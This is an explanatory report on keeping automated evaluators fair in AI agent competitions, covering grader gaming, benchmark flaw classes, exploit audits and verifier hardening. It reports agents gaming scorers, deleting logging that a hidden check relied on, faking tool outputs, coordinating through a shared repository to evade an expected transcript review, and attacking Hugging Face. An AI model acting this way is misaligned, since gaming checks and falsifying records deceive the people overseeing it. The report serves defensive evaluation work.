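# Keeping evaluators fair in competitions between AI agents

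## What an evaluator measures and what makes it fair

In competitions between AI agents, software scores the work of AI systems and picks the winner without a human jury. Developers and independent testers run these competitions to compare systems. Some also run them to produce better programs, by keeping the high scorers and altering them. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, usually with tools such as a terminal or a web browser. It consists of a language model and a harness, the code around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always measures the harness and the model working together.

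The evaluator is everything that turns an agent's work into a score: the tasks, the scoring code, any judges, and the rule that combines the results. Suppose an organiser sets a contest to write the fastest correct sorting program. Each entrant (an agent, or the team behind it) gets a task description and an hour at a terminal, and submits a program that should put any list of numbers into ascending order. A verifier, a program that checks an output and awards the score, runs the entry on some test lists and checks whether the numbers come out in order. A timer measures how long the run took, and a formula converts the times into points from 0 to 100. Even an evaluator this simple can go wrong in most of the important ways.

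### Three forms of competition

In many competitions, every entrant does the same fixed set of tasks separately, and the organiser ranks them by score on a leaderboard. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives agents reported problems from popular Python projects and accepts a fix only if the failing tests now pass and the other tests still do. In this form, the sorting contest gives every entrant the same lists.

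In a head-to-head tournament, an agent's result also depends on its opponents. For example, two sorting programs could race on lists that each side had picked to slow the other down. In *CodeClash* (2025), agents edit their own codebases, which then compete over several rounds. *CATArena* (2025) also runs repeated tournaments between coding agents.

Evolutionary search uses the score to breed new entrants. The organiser starts with a few simple programs, a language model alters the better-scoring ones, the evaluator scores the results, and the best become the parents of the next generation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, which works this way. The loop can run hundreds or thousands of times, so one slow sorting program can have many descendants. *RoboPhD* (2026) combines evolutionary search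 with head-to-head competition. It evolves agents and chooses among them by Elo ratings, which summarise head-to-head results as in chess.

### The parts of a score

What the organiser wants to know is target performance, here how fast and how correctly a program sorts the kind of lists that people would really give it. What the organiser gets is a score. It helps to write the score as a sum:

score = target performance + gaming + evaluator bias + random error

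Psychologists have long split a test result into a true score and an error, and the sum above splits the error further. This is a simplification because the parts can interact, but it separates problems that need different remedies.

Gaming is whatever raises the score without a matching rise in target performance. A program that recognises the test lists and prints stored answers has a target performance near zero and gets nearly all its points from gaming. Evaluators can sometimes measure how much of a score comes from gaming. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) take the score an agent got through a shortcut and subtract the score on the same task without it, using either a rerun or a defensible baseline. Where they had both scores, the difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, with 1.00 being full marks.

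Evaluator bias is a systematic difference in the scores of agents whose target performance is equal. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, found that some of its own tasks told agents to reach a stated threshold, but the scoring required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, this put models that followed the instruction at a disadvantage to models that ignored it. A file name can also cause bias. If the sorting verifier looks for a file called "sort.py" and the task description never mentions the name, agents whose harness happens to use it will pass and others will fail. The format of the scoring matters too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how different tests rank the same models. A multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests ranked them more like other multiple-choice tests did than like refusal tests in which a language model judged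 free-form answers.

Random error comes from chance differences between runs, such as a busy processor or a model that happens to try a bad idea first, and it shrinks with repetition. For example, an agent that solves half of all tasks will typically score within about 5 percentage points of 50% on 100 independent tasks, and within about 2.5 on 400. Repetition does not reduce gaming or bias, so a score with very little random error can still be wrong.

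### Fairness is not accuracy

An evaluator is fair if entrants with equal target performance have equal expected scores, meaning equal averages over many repetitions. Ordinary bad luck therefore does not make a contest unfair, though it may make a single result worthless. In terms of the sum, gaming and bias together must add the same amount, on average, to the scores of equally good entrants, but that amount need not be zero.

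That leaves room for an evaluator to be accurate on average and unfair, or fair and inaccurate. Take three sorting agents and two evaluators:

| Agent | Target performance | Expected score, evaluator X | Expected score, evaluator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| Q | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| R | 75 | 75 | 55 |

Evaluator X has an average error of zero, but it is unfair. It scores P and Q 20 points apart although they are equally good, and it ranks P first although R is the best of the three. Evaluator Y, perhaps because it runs on a slow machine, scores every agent 20 points too low but ranks them correctly. Y is therefore better for a contest, though someone who only wants to know how good the field is as a whole should prefer X.

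Fairness in this sense is a minimum requirement. If every entrant found the same exploit (a way of gaming a particular evaluator) and scored 100 points with it, the contest would be fair but would measure nothing. More often, some agents use a loophole and others don't, which effectively penalises the models that keep more closely to the intent of the instructions. The *Background* to the account of cheating from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, makes this point. Closing an exploit therefore improves fairness as well as accuracy.

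The definition is hard to apply because nobody observes "equal target performance" directly. Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance when it works the same way for different groups of people. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, argues that we cannot assume this even between language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, checked it on HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour. They grouped models by their estimated overall tendency to refuse, then compared OpenAI and Anthropic models within each group, prompt by prompt. On a handful of prompts, models with the same overall tendency still scored differently depending on their developer.

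Most of this apparent bias went away when the researchers matched the models on narrower scores, for instance by scoring copyright requests separately from direct harmful requests. HarmBench probably measures several things at once, and the two developers' models are probably good at different ones. But with 21 models from one company and 11 from the other, real differences between developers remain possible. The same problem would arise in the sorting contest if one agent's program were quick on short lists and another's on long ones. Until the organiser decides how much each kind of list should count, nobody can tell whether a gap between the two is bias or a correct result.

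### Cheating without a cheat

For gaming by AI models there is an official definition of sorts. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, say that evaluation cheating occurs when a model "exploits a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure" and the way somebody has implemented it, and so solves the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They divide cheating into two categories:

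- **Solution contamination:** the model gets at information that improperly reveals the solution, such as a walkthrough on the internet or a later version of the code that it is supposed to repair.
- **Grader gaming:** the model exploits a gap in the automated scoring, and its work scores highly without fulfilling the spirit of the task. Commenting out the checks in a set of software tests is an example.

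Shao and colleagues describe a real case of solution contamination close to the running example. The task was to find a good sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any list of a given length, and the task description mentioned a publicly documented optimum with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted the published network, the record of its run showed no independent search, and the grader awarded full marks. The answer was correct, but it wasn't evidence that the agent could discover sorting networks.

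Grader gaming is older than language-model agents. *GenProg* is a program that repairs faulty software by evolution, keeping variants that pass more tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, reports that MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program with a bug. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

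GenProg had no intent to deceive; it made changes and kept the ones that scored well. CAISI's definition of cheating doesn't require intent on the model's part either. A solution counts as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no stated rule. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, that aims at a goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. AISI's definition also doesn't necessarily imply deceptive intent, but unlike CAISI's, it includes failed attempts. CAISI's definition is more useful for working out how much a score is inflated, because failed attempts don't inflate it, while AISI's is more useful for understanding how an agent behaves.

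The empty list is also a false pass, meaning work that the evaluator wrongly accepts. A false fail is work that it wrongly rejects. Anthropic gives an example from CORE-Bench, where the grader marked "96.12" as wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark, then 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and put the model in a less restrictive harness. Both kinds of error can occur without gaming, and either one biases the results when it affects some entrants more than others of equal merit.

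False passes matter more when correct work is rare. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. If one program in ten is correct, about 68% of the accepted programs are correct. If only one in a hundred is correct, the figure falls to about 16%, because the wrong programs that pass now outnumber the correct ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that generates many candidates and submits one at random from those the verifier accepts. The system's chance of success is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, multiplied by the share of accepted work that is correct. Generating more candidates raises only the first number, so when one program in a hundred is correct, the chance of success never exceeds about 16%.

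### Why selection makes small flaws matter

A contest that keeps or copies the top scorer does worse than one that chooses at random from what the evaluator accepts, because it selects for extreme scores.

Suppose that one in 1,000 altered sorting programs happens to exploit a flaw in the evaluator. On a leaderboard with 20 such programs, the chance that at least one exploits it is about 2%, and the organiser may never learn that the flaw exists. In an evolutionary search that produces 2,000 independent variants, the chance is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. A single such variant is enough, because selection then copies it and the exploit is no longer rare among the descendants.

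The calculation assumes that variants are independent, but in a real search they come from the same model and often from the same parents. If exploits cluster in a few families, the chance of seeing at least one is lower than the formula gives. The rate of one in 1,000 is plausible, though. CAISI found that at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs contained a success due to solution contamination, and at least 0.2% contained one due to grader gaming. Rates in evolutionary search can be far higher.

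In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) had agents evolve programs for packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. With the stronger of two models, a reviewing agent flagged about 8% of the programs as exploits in one set-up and 17% in another; with the weaker model, it flagged none. The best valid score was about 2.636. In runs without the reviewing agent, the best recorded score exceeded 10^10.

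With their settings, such a program could quickly take over. The search kept several separate populations of at most five programs each, and 70% of the time it drew the next parent from the top fifth by score, which in a full population is a single program. An exploit in that position would be the parent of most new variants. Even so, after the researchers excluded every score above 3, the unreviewed runs with the stronger model still contained a valid packing as good as the best from the reviewed runs. However, there were only two runs per set-up, and an exploit that raised the score by 2% would have been harder to spot than a score of ten billion for circles in a unit square.

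People who run these searches seem to regard gaming the evaluator as a normal part of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), gaming is a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments and was still common after an AI critic had checked the set-up for known loopholes. It can also spread in ways other than the copying of high scorers. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that code that games the evaluator can pass from one agent to another, and that task allocation can come to favour the agents that use it.

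Selection also favors candidates whose scores are raised by lucky random error or by the evaluator's bias. If a judge slightly prefers programs with long comments, the comments will get longer every generation, even if the judge never changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) separates evaluator drift, in which the criteria shift, from the distortion that a fixed but biased evaluator produces by repeatedly choosing the wrong candidates.

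All this is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes the familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". How badly the measure fails depends on the size of the largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, which in a contest would combine gaming, bias and random error. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If very large discrepancies are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal itself, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a *worse* result. The circle-packing record is an example, since no honest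 packing scored much above 2.636 and every score far above that came from an exploit. An organiser therefore needs to know how many points an agent could gain from the evaluator's worst flaw, as well as how often agents are likely to find it.

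## Finding the ways an agent can score without doing the task

An organiser can look for an evaluator's worst flaw before a contest opens by working backwards from the final score. For each number or file that the scoring code reads, the organiser asks what produced it, and whether the agent could have produced it instead or changed the program that did. The organiser then asks the same about that earlier step, until every path ends at something the agent can't touch. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, suggest asking of each input the scorer reads, "what if the agent controlled this?"

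In the sorting contest, an entry's points depend on its running time and on whether its output passes a check. If the verifier loads entries into the same process as the timer, they share its memory and may be able to change the recorded time. The verifier checks a file of sorted numbers, so if the previous run left a correct file in the same folder, an entry that writes nothing will pass. An agent that finds the test lists during its hour at the terminal can store the answers. The organiser also has to trace what happens when something goes wrong. If the scorer leaves crashed runs out of the average instead of counting them as failures, it rewards a program that crashes on every list it can't sort quickly.

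Almost everything on this list involves files, processes and permissions rather than sorting, and the list grows as the agent gets more tools. NIST considers gaming a particularly acute problem in tests of agents because agents can often write and run code or use the internet.

### What evolutionary search has turned up

A search that calls an evaluator thousands of times will often find ways to score without doing the task that the organiser left off the list. This happened with AlphaEvolve, even though its evaluators look hard to fool. The 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* mostly ask for a mathematical object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible, and the evaluator computes that quantity. The researchers still saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions.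 The faults included unreliable answers from cheap language models and verifiers that tested a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere.

The second kind of fault can occur when a function has to stay positive between 0 and 1, but the verifier tests it only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The wave cos(200πx) equals 1 at every one of those points but falls to −1 halfway between them. If negative values help the score, selection will favour functions like this, and the verifier will pass them all. Retesting the winners at points shifted by half a step would expose this one.

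The researchers noticed the cheating during their experiments, and they could check some results without relying on the evaluator. When AlphaEvolve produced promising Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction), they asked a second AI system to derive a formula for the size of the sets and compared it with the sizes they had computed for several prime numbers. In one case, a third system turned the proof into a form that a computer can check.

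In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent rewrites its own code, and an archive keeps the resulting versions as possible parents. In a side experiment for *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the researchers tried to evolve agents that didn't invent tool use. An agent invents tool use when it writes text that looks like a tool's output, such as a set of passing tests, without having run the tool. The agents' code logged special markers around real tool calls, and a hidden check used the markers to detect fakes. Variant 96 in the archive raised its score honestly, but variant 114 removed the code that logged the markers, so the check could no longer detect fakes even though the variant was no more truthful.

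The agents never saw the check itself, but it relied on a log that their own code wrote, and the system was designed to let them edit that code. Tracing the score back one step would have led to that log. The archive helped the researchers because it records every change along each line of descent, so anyone who reads the changes can see the deletion.

The machine's main results, on coding tasks, look sounder. Its score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%, and the best agent from that run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a coding benchmark not used in its evolution, against 14.2% for the original agent. A trick that worked only on SWE-bench's tests wouldn't have carried over. Evolving agents on Polyglot and testing them on SWE-bench produced a smaller gain, from 20.0% to 24.5%. In *Hyperagents*, which describes the machine's successor, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the scoring and the choice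 of parents outside the agents' control and hid the final test tasks. They warn that even with those tasks hidden, agents may still game the score used during the search.

In the best-known case, the Japanese startup Sakana AI used evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics chips (GPUs). The evaluator checked that each kernel gave the right output, then measured how much faster it ran than the same operation in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a median speed-up of 1.34 times across 250 tasks, with 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another.

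Outsiders couldn't reproduce the speed-ups that Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. By 24 February 2025 the company had apologised, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025). A memory flaw in the scoring code had sometimes let the system skip the correctness check, and the system could also exploit weaknesses in individual tasks.

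Halfacree reports that Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. The developers therefore knew that their search could cheat. They fixed one way of cheating but published while another still worked.

A simple calculation can flag some impossible results. A GPU that moves 3 terabytes of data per second needs at least a millisecond to read and write 3 gigabytes, however good the code is, so a kernel that finishes sooner has almost certainly skipped some of the work. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that Sakana used, includes guidance on judging whether a claimed speed is plausible. It also lists common ways of gaming the benchmark, such as calling existing high-level routines instead of writing a kernel.

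Later the same year, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a new version of the search on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 once they excluded the flawed tasks, where some kernels had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. In some KernelBench tasks the correct outputs were so close to zero that rounding error could hide a wrong answer. In others the output barely changed from one random input to the next. Some had slow PyTorch baselines, which would make competent code look exceptionally fast. The drop in average speed-up therefore probably reflects the removal of some honest work on flawed tasks as well as cheating.

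The suspect kernels also made work for other researchers, because Sakana had released an archive of about 30,000 kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own system with the archive on 59 problems, and had to review the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each one. It rejected any kernel that gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, then went on to the next fastest.

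### Eight classes of flaw and an automated audit

Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of gaming and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. The examples below come from benchmarks they examined.

| Class | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in a container that still holds files the agent added |
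| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | One part of NetArena had all 5,000 questions and answers in a public repository |
| Remote code execution | The evaluator runs text supplied by the agent as code | AgentBench did this with some answers to its database tasks |
| Judge prompt injection | The agent's text can pass for instructions to a model judge | WebArena put answers into the judge's prompt with nothing to mark them off |
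| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts an answer for containing the right words | WebArena accepted some long answers that contained the expected short one |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scorer checks something other than success at the task | MLE-bench did not treat a crash during scoring as a failure |
| Trusting untrusted output | The evaluator believes a result that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE read the reward from a folder open to the agent |
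| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't need | AgentBench ran some of its software with full administrator rights |

The classes overlap. Wang and colleagues use the SWE-bench flaw as their example of isolation failure, but they list it under trusting untrusted output in their table of results. Both labels fit, since the agent's files can change the test results and the evaluator accepts the changed results. The label matters little as long as the organiser includes the flaw on the list.

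The researchers turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. Most concern the design, for example whether the scoring code runs outside the agent's container. One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that gives empty responses to every task, and to treat any score above zero as a sign of a flaw. In the sorting contest, an entry that returned an empty list would have exposed the fault that GenProg exploited.

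Going through 30 questions by hand for every benchmark, and again after every revision, is slow. The researchers therefore built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent (Claude Code, in their experiments) through an audit in three stages:

1. **Reconnaissance:** the agent reads the benchmark's code, finds the scoring functions, and maps the places where data under an agent's control meets the evaluator. It also makes a list of all the tasks.
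2. **Flaw scan:** it goes through the eight classes and records each suspected flaw with its location, its severity and the tasks it affects. Conventional code-analysis tools help with patterns such as running untrusted text, but they are poor at finding errors of logic.
3. **Exploit construction:** it writes an exploit, runs it, and revises it to raise the score on as many tasks as possible without doing any of them.

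The third stage exists because a suspected flaw is hard to confirm by argument, whereas anyone can look at a score. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions a model would have during a real run. Tampering with the benchmark beforehand doesn't count.

Wang and colleagues audited ten popular benchmarks, which cover software engineering, web browsing, desktop computing and other work. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. The exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task, the exploit passed all the database tasks but scored below 90% overall.

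The near-perfect scores are stronger evidence than the 219 flaws because each score came from an exploit that ran. An AI agent reported many of the flaws after reading the code, and one exploit per benchmark can't have confirmed them all. An audit that finds no flaws wouldn't prove that an evaluator is safe either, since the auditing agent can miss some.

Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and those that affected every task did nearly all the damage. Isolation failure and trusting untrusted output were each a major flaw in four of the ten benchmarks. An agent can exploit either without knowing anything about the individual task. An organiser with only a day should therefore check where the scoring code runs and which files it relies on before checking individual tasks. Wang and colleagues found, when they tried to patch the benchmarks, that such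 flaws can be much harder to repair than to find.

### Does a built exploit say anything about ordinary agents?

BenchJack was told to cheat and could read the scoring code, whereas an ordinary agent is given a task to do and may never see the scorer. BenchJack's near-perfect scores therefore don't show that any real entrant has used the same flaws, or that published scores on these benchmarks are fake. On SWE-bench Verified, where BenchJack scored almost perfectly, CAISI confirmed cheating in a few runs per thousand in its logs, although it presents its figures as minimums.

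Ordinary agents do cheat, though. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for studying gaming, found explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Wang and colleagues also cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. Without anyone building the exploit for it, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' own version history.

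How much an exploit matters depends on which entrants use it and how often. Suppose a flaw gives full marks on any task. If every entrant uses it on 3 tasks in 1,000, it adds at most 0.3 percentage points to anyone's score, and the ranking will hardly change. If one entrant uses it on every task, that entrant scores 100% and wins. Building a working exploit shows that the second outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

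That probability is likely to be higher in a competition than in a routine test. The entrant may be a team of people who have read the scoring code, which is often public, and who can deliberately do what BenchJack did. Evolutionary search can exploit flaws without anyone intending it, because selection keeps whatever scores well. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use an audit to discount past results, but it is a poor reason to leave the flaws unfixed before a contest.

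### The ExploitGym incident

The objection also assumes that agents won't go to much trouble to find out how a scorer works, but in July 2026 a large number of them did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes what happened when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and bring back a "flag", data that proves the break-in. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, but they all installed software through the same package repository, and some noticed they could leave messages there for others to read.

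About 1,200 agents used this message board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended vulnerability, so agents can score on them only by cheating. Agents on the board worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, which gave them the right answer to every task. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says this took them less than four hours.

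The agents could have submitted the flag at this point and earned a perfect score, because as far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended vulnerability. They spent the next few days trying to get around the check they expected.

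Hundreds of agents worked on the problem together. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others looked for ways to alter their transcripts or interfere with the scoring. To learn more about the scorer, they set traps that would send information back to the board after an agent submitted its work. Some agents risked failing their own task so that the others could learn from the result.

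About 700 agents also joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim. By 13 July, the end of the period METR examined, the agents had not found a general way past the scorer they imagined.

The agents learned to fake records of their own actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contain a tool call whose recorded output was false. All the fakes METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but an organiser who plans to catch cheats by reading transcripts should add the transcripts to the list of things an agent might control.

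It is unclear from the incident how common such behaviour is. METR studied agents that had used the message board, a small minority of those launched, and had to rely on AI agents that made mistakes for much of the reading. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal OpenAI research model that the company called highly persistent, though METR's understanding is that nobody had built that model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. Most of the others were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol with some cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

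A review of the scoring code alone would have missed the package repository, because it played no part in the scoring. Agents had gained administrator access to it in June, and their heavy use of it caused an outage in early July. OpenAI worked on the flaw behind the administrator access and switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which wiped the old messages. But agents could still leave messages with only the permissions they needed to install software, and they were talking to each other again about a day after the new runs began.

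## Separating agents from the scorer and repairing its flaws

An organiser can block most of the ways an agent could tamper with its score by running the scorer in an environment the agent has never had access to. The agent works in one environment, usually a container, which has its own isolated files and programs. When the agent finishes, the organiser's software copies out only the files the task asked for, starts a second, clean container, and scores them there. In the sorting contest, only the entrant's sorting program would be copied. Anything else the agent left behind, such as a doctored copy of Python or a background process, stays in the first container.

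*MELD* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that works on 22 machine-learning tasks while private evaluators outside its workspace score every candidate. The agents can't reach the test labels or the scoring files, and the system still restores both before each validation. In the game-theory tasks, where a candidate strategy plays against an opponent program, the evaluator also protects the opponent's files and builds a clean directory for every scoring, so that one candidate can't leave anything behind for the next. That matters in any search that scores many related programs in a row. The set-up is a good model to copy, though a description alone doesn't show that the defences would withstand an attack.

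### What separation stops

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how well separation works by itself on tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. To decide which files to copy out, their software ran a reference solution in a throwaway container and recorded what changed. They then told Claude Opus 5 to cheat and gave it descriptions of eight known exploits. Most replace a program that the verifier relies on, such as the Python interpreter, with a fake that reports success. With these descriptions, its attacks succeeded in 95.4% of trials on the original tasks and in 18.3% after separation.

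When Opus 5 could read the verifier's source code instead, separation only lowered its success rate from 99.3% to 96.1%. A verifier that accepts an empty list as sorted will accept it in a clean container too. The list of files to copy can also include too much. In one task, the software copied the agent's whole working folder, including tests the agent had put there, which replaced the real ones.

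Some entries, such as sorting programs and GPU kernels, have to run before anyone can score them. They run next to the verifier, inside the clean container, and may interfere with it. For KernelBench, Zeng and colleagues therefore moved the timing into a separate process. A later repair to one task also ran the submitted kernel under an unprivileged user account and blocked its access to the reference code.

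### Attack, repair and check

The flaws that survive separation need individual repairs, and language models can do much of this work. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, set three agents to work in turn: a hacker that looks for exploits, a fixer that patches the verifier, and a solver that checks whether honest work still passes. Zeng and colleagues' later version starts from a separated environment and adds more checks. It also starts with a collection of legitimate solutions, taken from earlier runs by weaker models and from the reference solutions. Each round has five steps:

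1. **Attack:** the hacker reads the verifier's code and the list of files to be copied, then has up to three attempts at full marks without doing the task. A model judge decides whether a successful attempt was an exploit or an honest solution.
2. **Repair:** the fixer studies the exploit and edits the verifier, the list of files or the agent's environment.
3. **Patch review:** a model compares the versions before and after the patch. It blocks changes that weaken a real check, hide the tests or alter what counts as completing the task.
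4. **Replay:** the software runs the collected legitimate solutions against the patched version, and all of them must pass.
5. **Fresh solve:** a solver that has seen neither the verifier nor the reference solution attempts the original task. If it passes, its solution can join the collection.

If a patch fails one of the checks, the fixer gets the reasons and tries again. Once a patch passes, the hacker attacks the new version. The loop runs for up to 15 rounds and usually stops early if all three attacks in a round fail.

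The checks catch different mistakes. Patch review checks whether the fixer blocked an exploit by quietly changing the task, and replay catches fixes that block an exploit by rejecting nearly everything. But replay covers only existing solutions. In a task to write an image classifier, the hacker had been looking up answers from file names, so the fixer added checks on the images' content and shortened the list of files to copy. All 11 stored solutions passed, but the fresh solver's program failed because it needed a file that was no longer on the list. The fixer put the file back and kept the new checks.

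Zeng and colleagues also ran the loop with checks removed. With no checks, Opus 5's honest solve rate ended at 71.2%, compared with 91.2% for the full loop. Attacks by an agent that could read the verifier also succeeded less often without the checks (57.5% against 63.1%), so an organiser who tracked only attacks would have picked the version that failed far more honest work. Removing only replay lowered the honest solve rate to 87.6%. Removing only the patch review or only the fresh solve didn't lower it, but attacks succeeded somewhat more often. The evidence for replay is therefore stronger than for the other two checks, where it rests partly on cases like the image classifier.

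Running a repair is a more reliable check than asking a model whether it works. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model write new tests to block known exploits on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 61.9% rejected it. In a run that did not filter out such tests, a model judge reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Eight tasks is a tiny sample, and current models may well do better than Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the tests. Whichever model writes the tests, developers can check each one with little effort by running it on the reference solution, which must pass, and on the exploit, which must fail.

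### Results on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks

Zeng and colleagues had a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, do the attacking and repairing on Terminal-Bench. They then tested the results with three stronger ones: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The idea is that an organiser may have to prepare a contest today for agents that don't exist yet. Each test model had three attempts at every task under each of four conditions:

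- **Legitimate solving:** the agent gets the original instructions and does the task honestly.
- **Unhinted attack:** the agent gets the task, the working environment and an instruction to earn the reward by cheating. It gets no verifier code and no descriptions of exploits.
- **Hinted attack:** the agent gets the same, plus the eight descriptions of known exploits, but still no verifier code.
- **Verifier-aware attack:** the agent gets the instruction to cheat, the current verifier code and the list of files to be copied, but no descriptions of exploits.

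"Unhinted" thus means that nobody told the agent how to cheat, but somebody did tell it to. An attack counted as a success only if it earned full marks and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, confirmed that it was an exploit. These are the percentages of trials in which Opus 5 succeeded:

| Condition | Original tasks | After separation | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate solving | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
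| Unhinted attack | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Hinted attack | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Verifier-aware attack | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |

The other two models followed the same pattern. After the full loop, their unhinted attacks succeeded about 8% of the time. Their verifier-aware attacks succeeded 49.3% of the time for Sol and 40.2% for Gemini. The rate at which each of the three models solved tasks legitimately stayed within about two percentage points of its original level.

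This is a large improvement for a leaderboard that hides its verifier and allows one attempt, but a much smaller one for a contest with a public verifier or many attempts. At least one of Opus 5's three verifier-aware attacks still succeeded on 71.6% of the tasks. That figure is more relevant to an evolutionary search, which needs only one success, and it would probably be higher with more than three attempts.

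The starting rates are weak evidence about benchmarks in general, because Luna could both solve and exploit all 102 tasks. In a broader audit, Zhong and colleagues told three leading models to cheat without showing them the verifiers, and found exploits for 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks, or 16%. Zeng and colleagues put the figure at 22% of 1,860 tasks.

The loop also worked less well on some other tasks. On 155 tasks from SETA, an automatically generated collection, Opus 5's unhinted attacks still succeeded in 35.1% of trials after the loop, and Gemini's legitimate solve rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. On 53 KernelBench tasks, Opus 5's unhinted attacks fell to zero, but its verifier-aware attacks still succeeded in 81.1% of trials. Most organisers could afford the model calls, which cost about $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench, excluding some of the judging and reviewing.

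### One repair or many

Zeng and colleagues also tested a cheaper plan, which collects up to 15 successful attacks per task and then makes a single repair. With the checks on honest solutions, Opus 5's verifier-aware attacks still succeeded in 83.3% of trials. Without the checks, the rate was 72.5%, but legitimate solving fell to 83.0%. The full loop did better than the unchecked version on both measures and roughly matched the checked version on legitimate solving. It also cost about six times as much as the single-repair plan, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computing rather than from alternating attacks and repairs.

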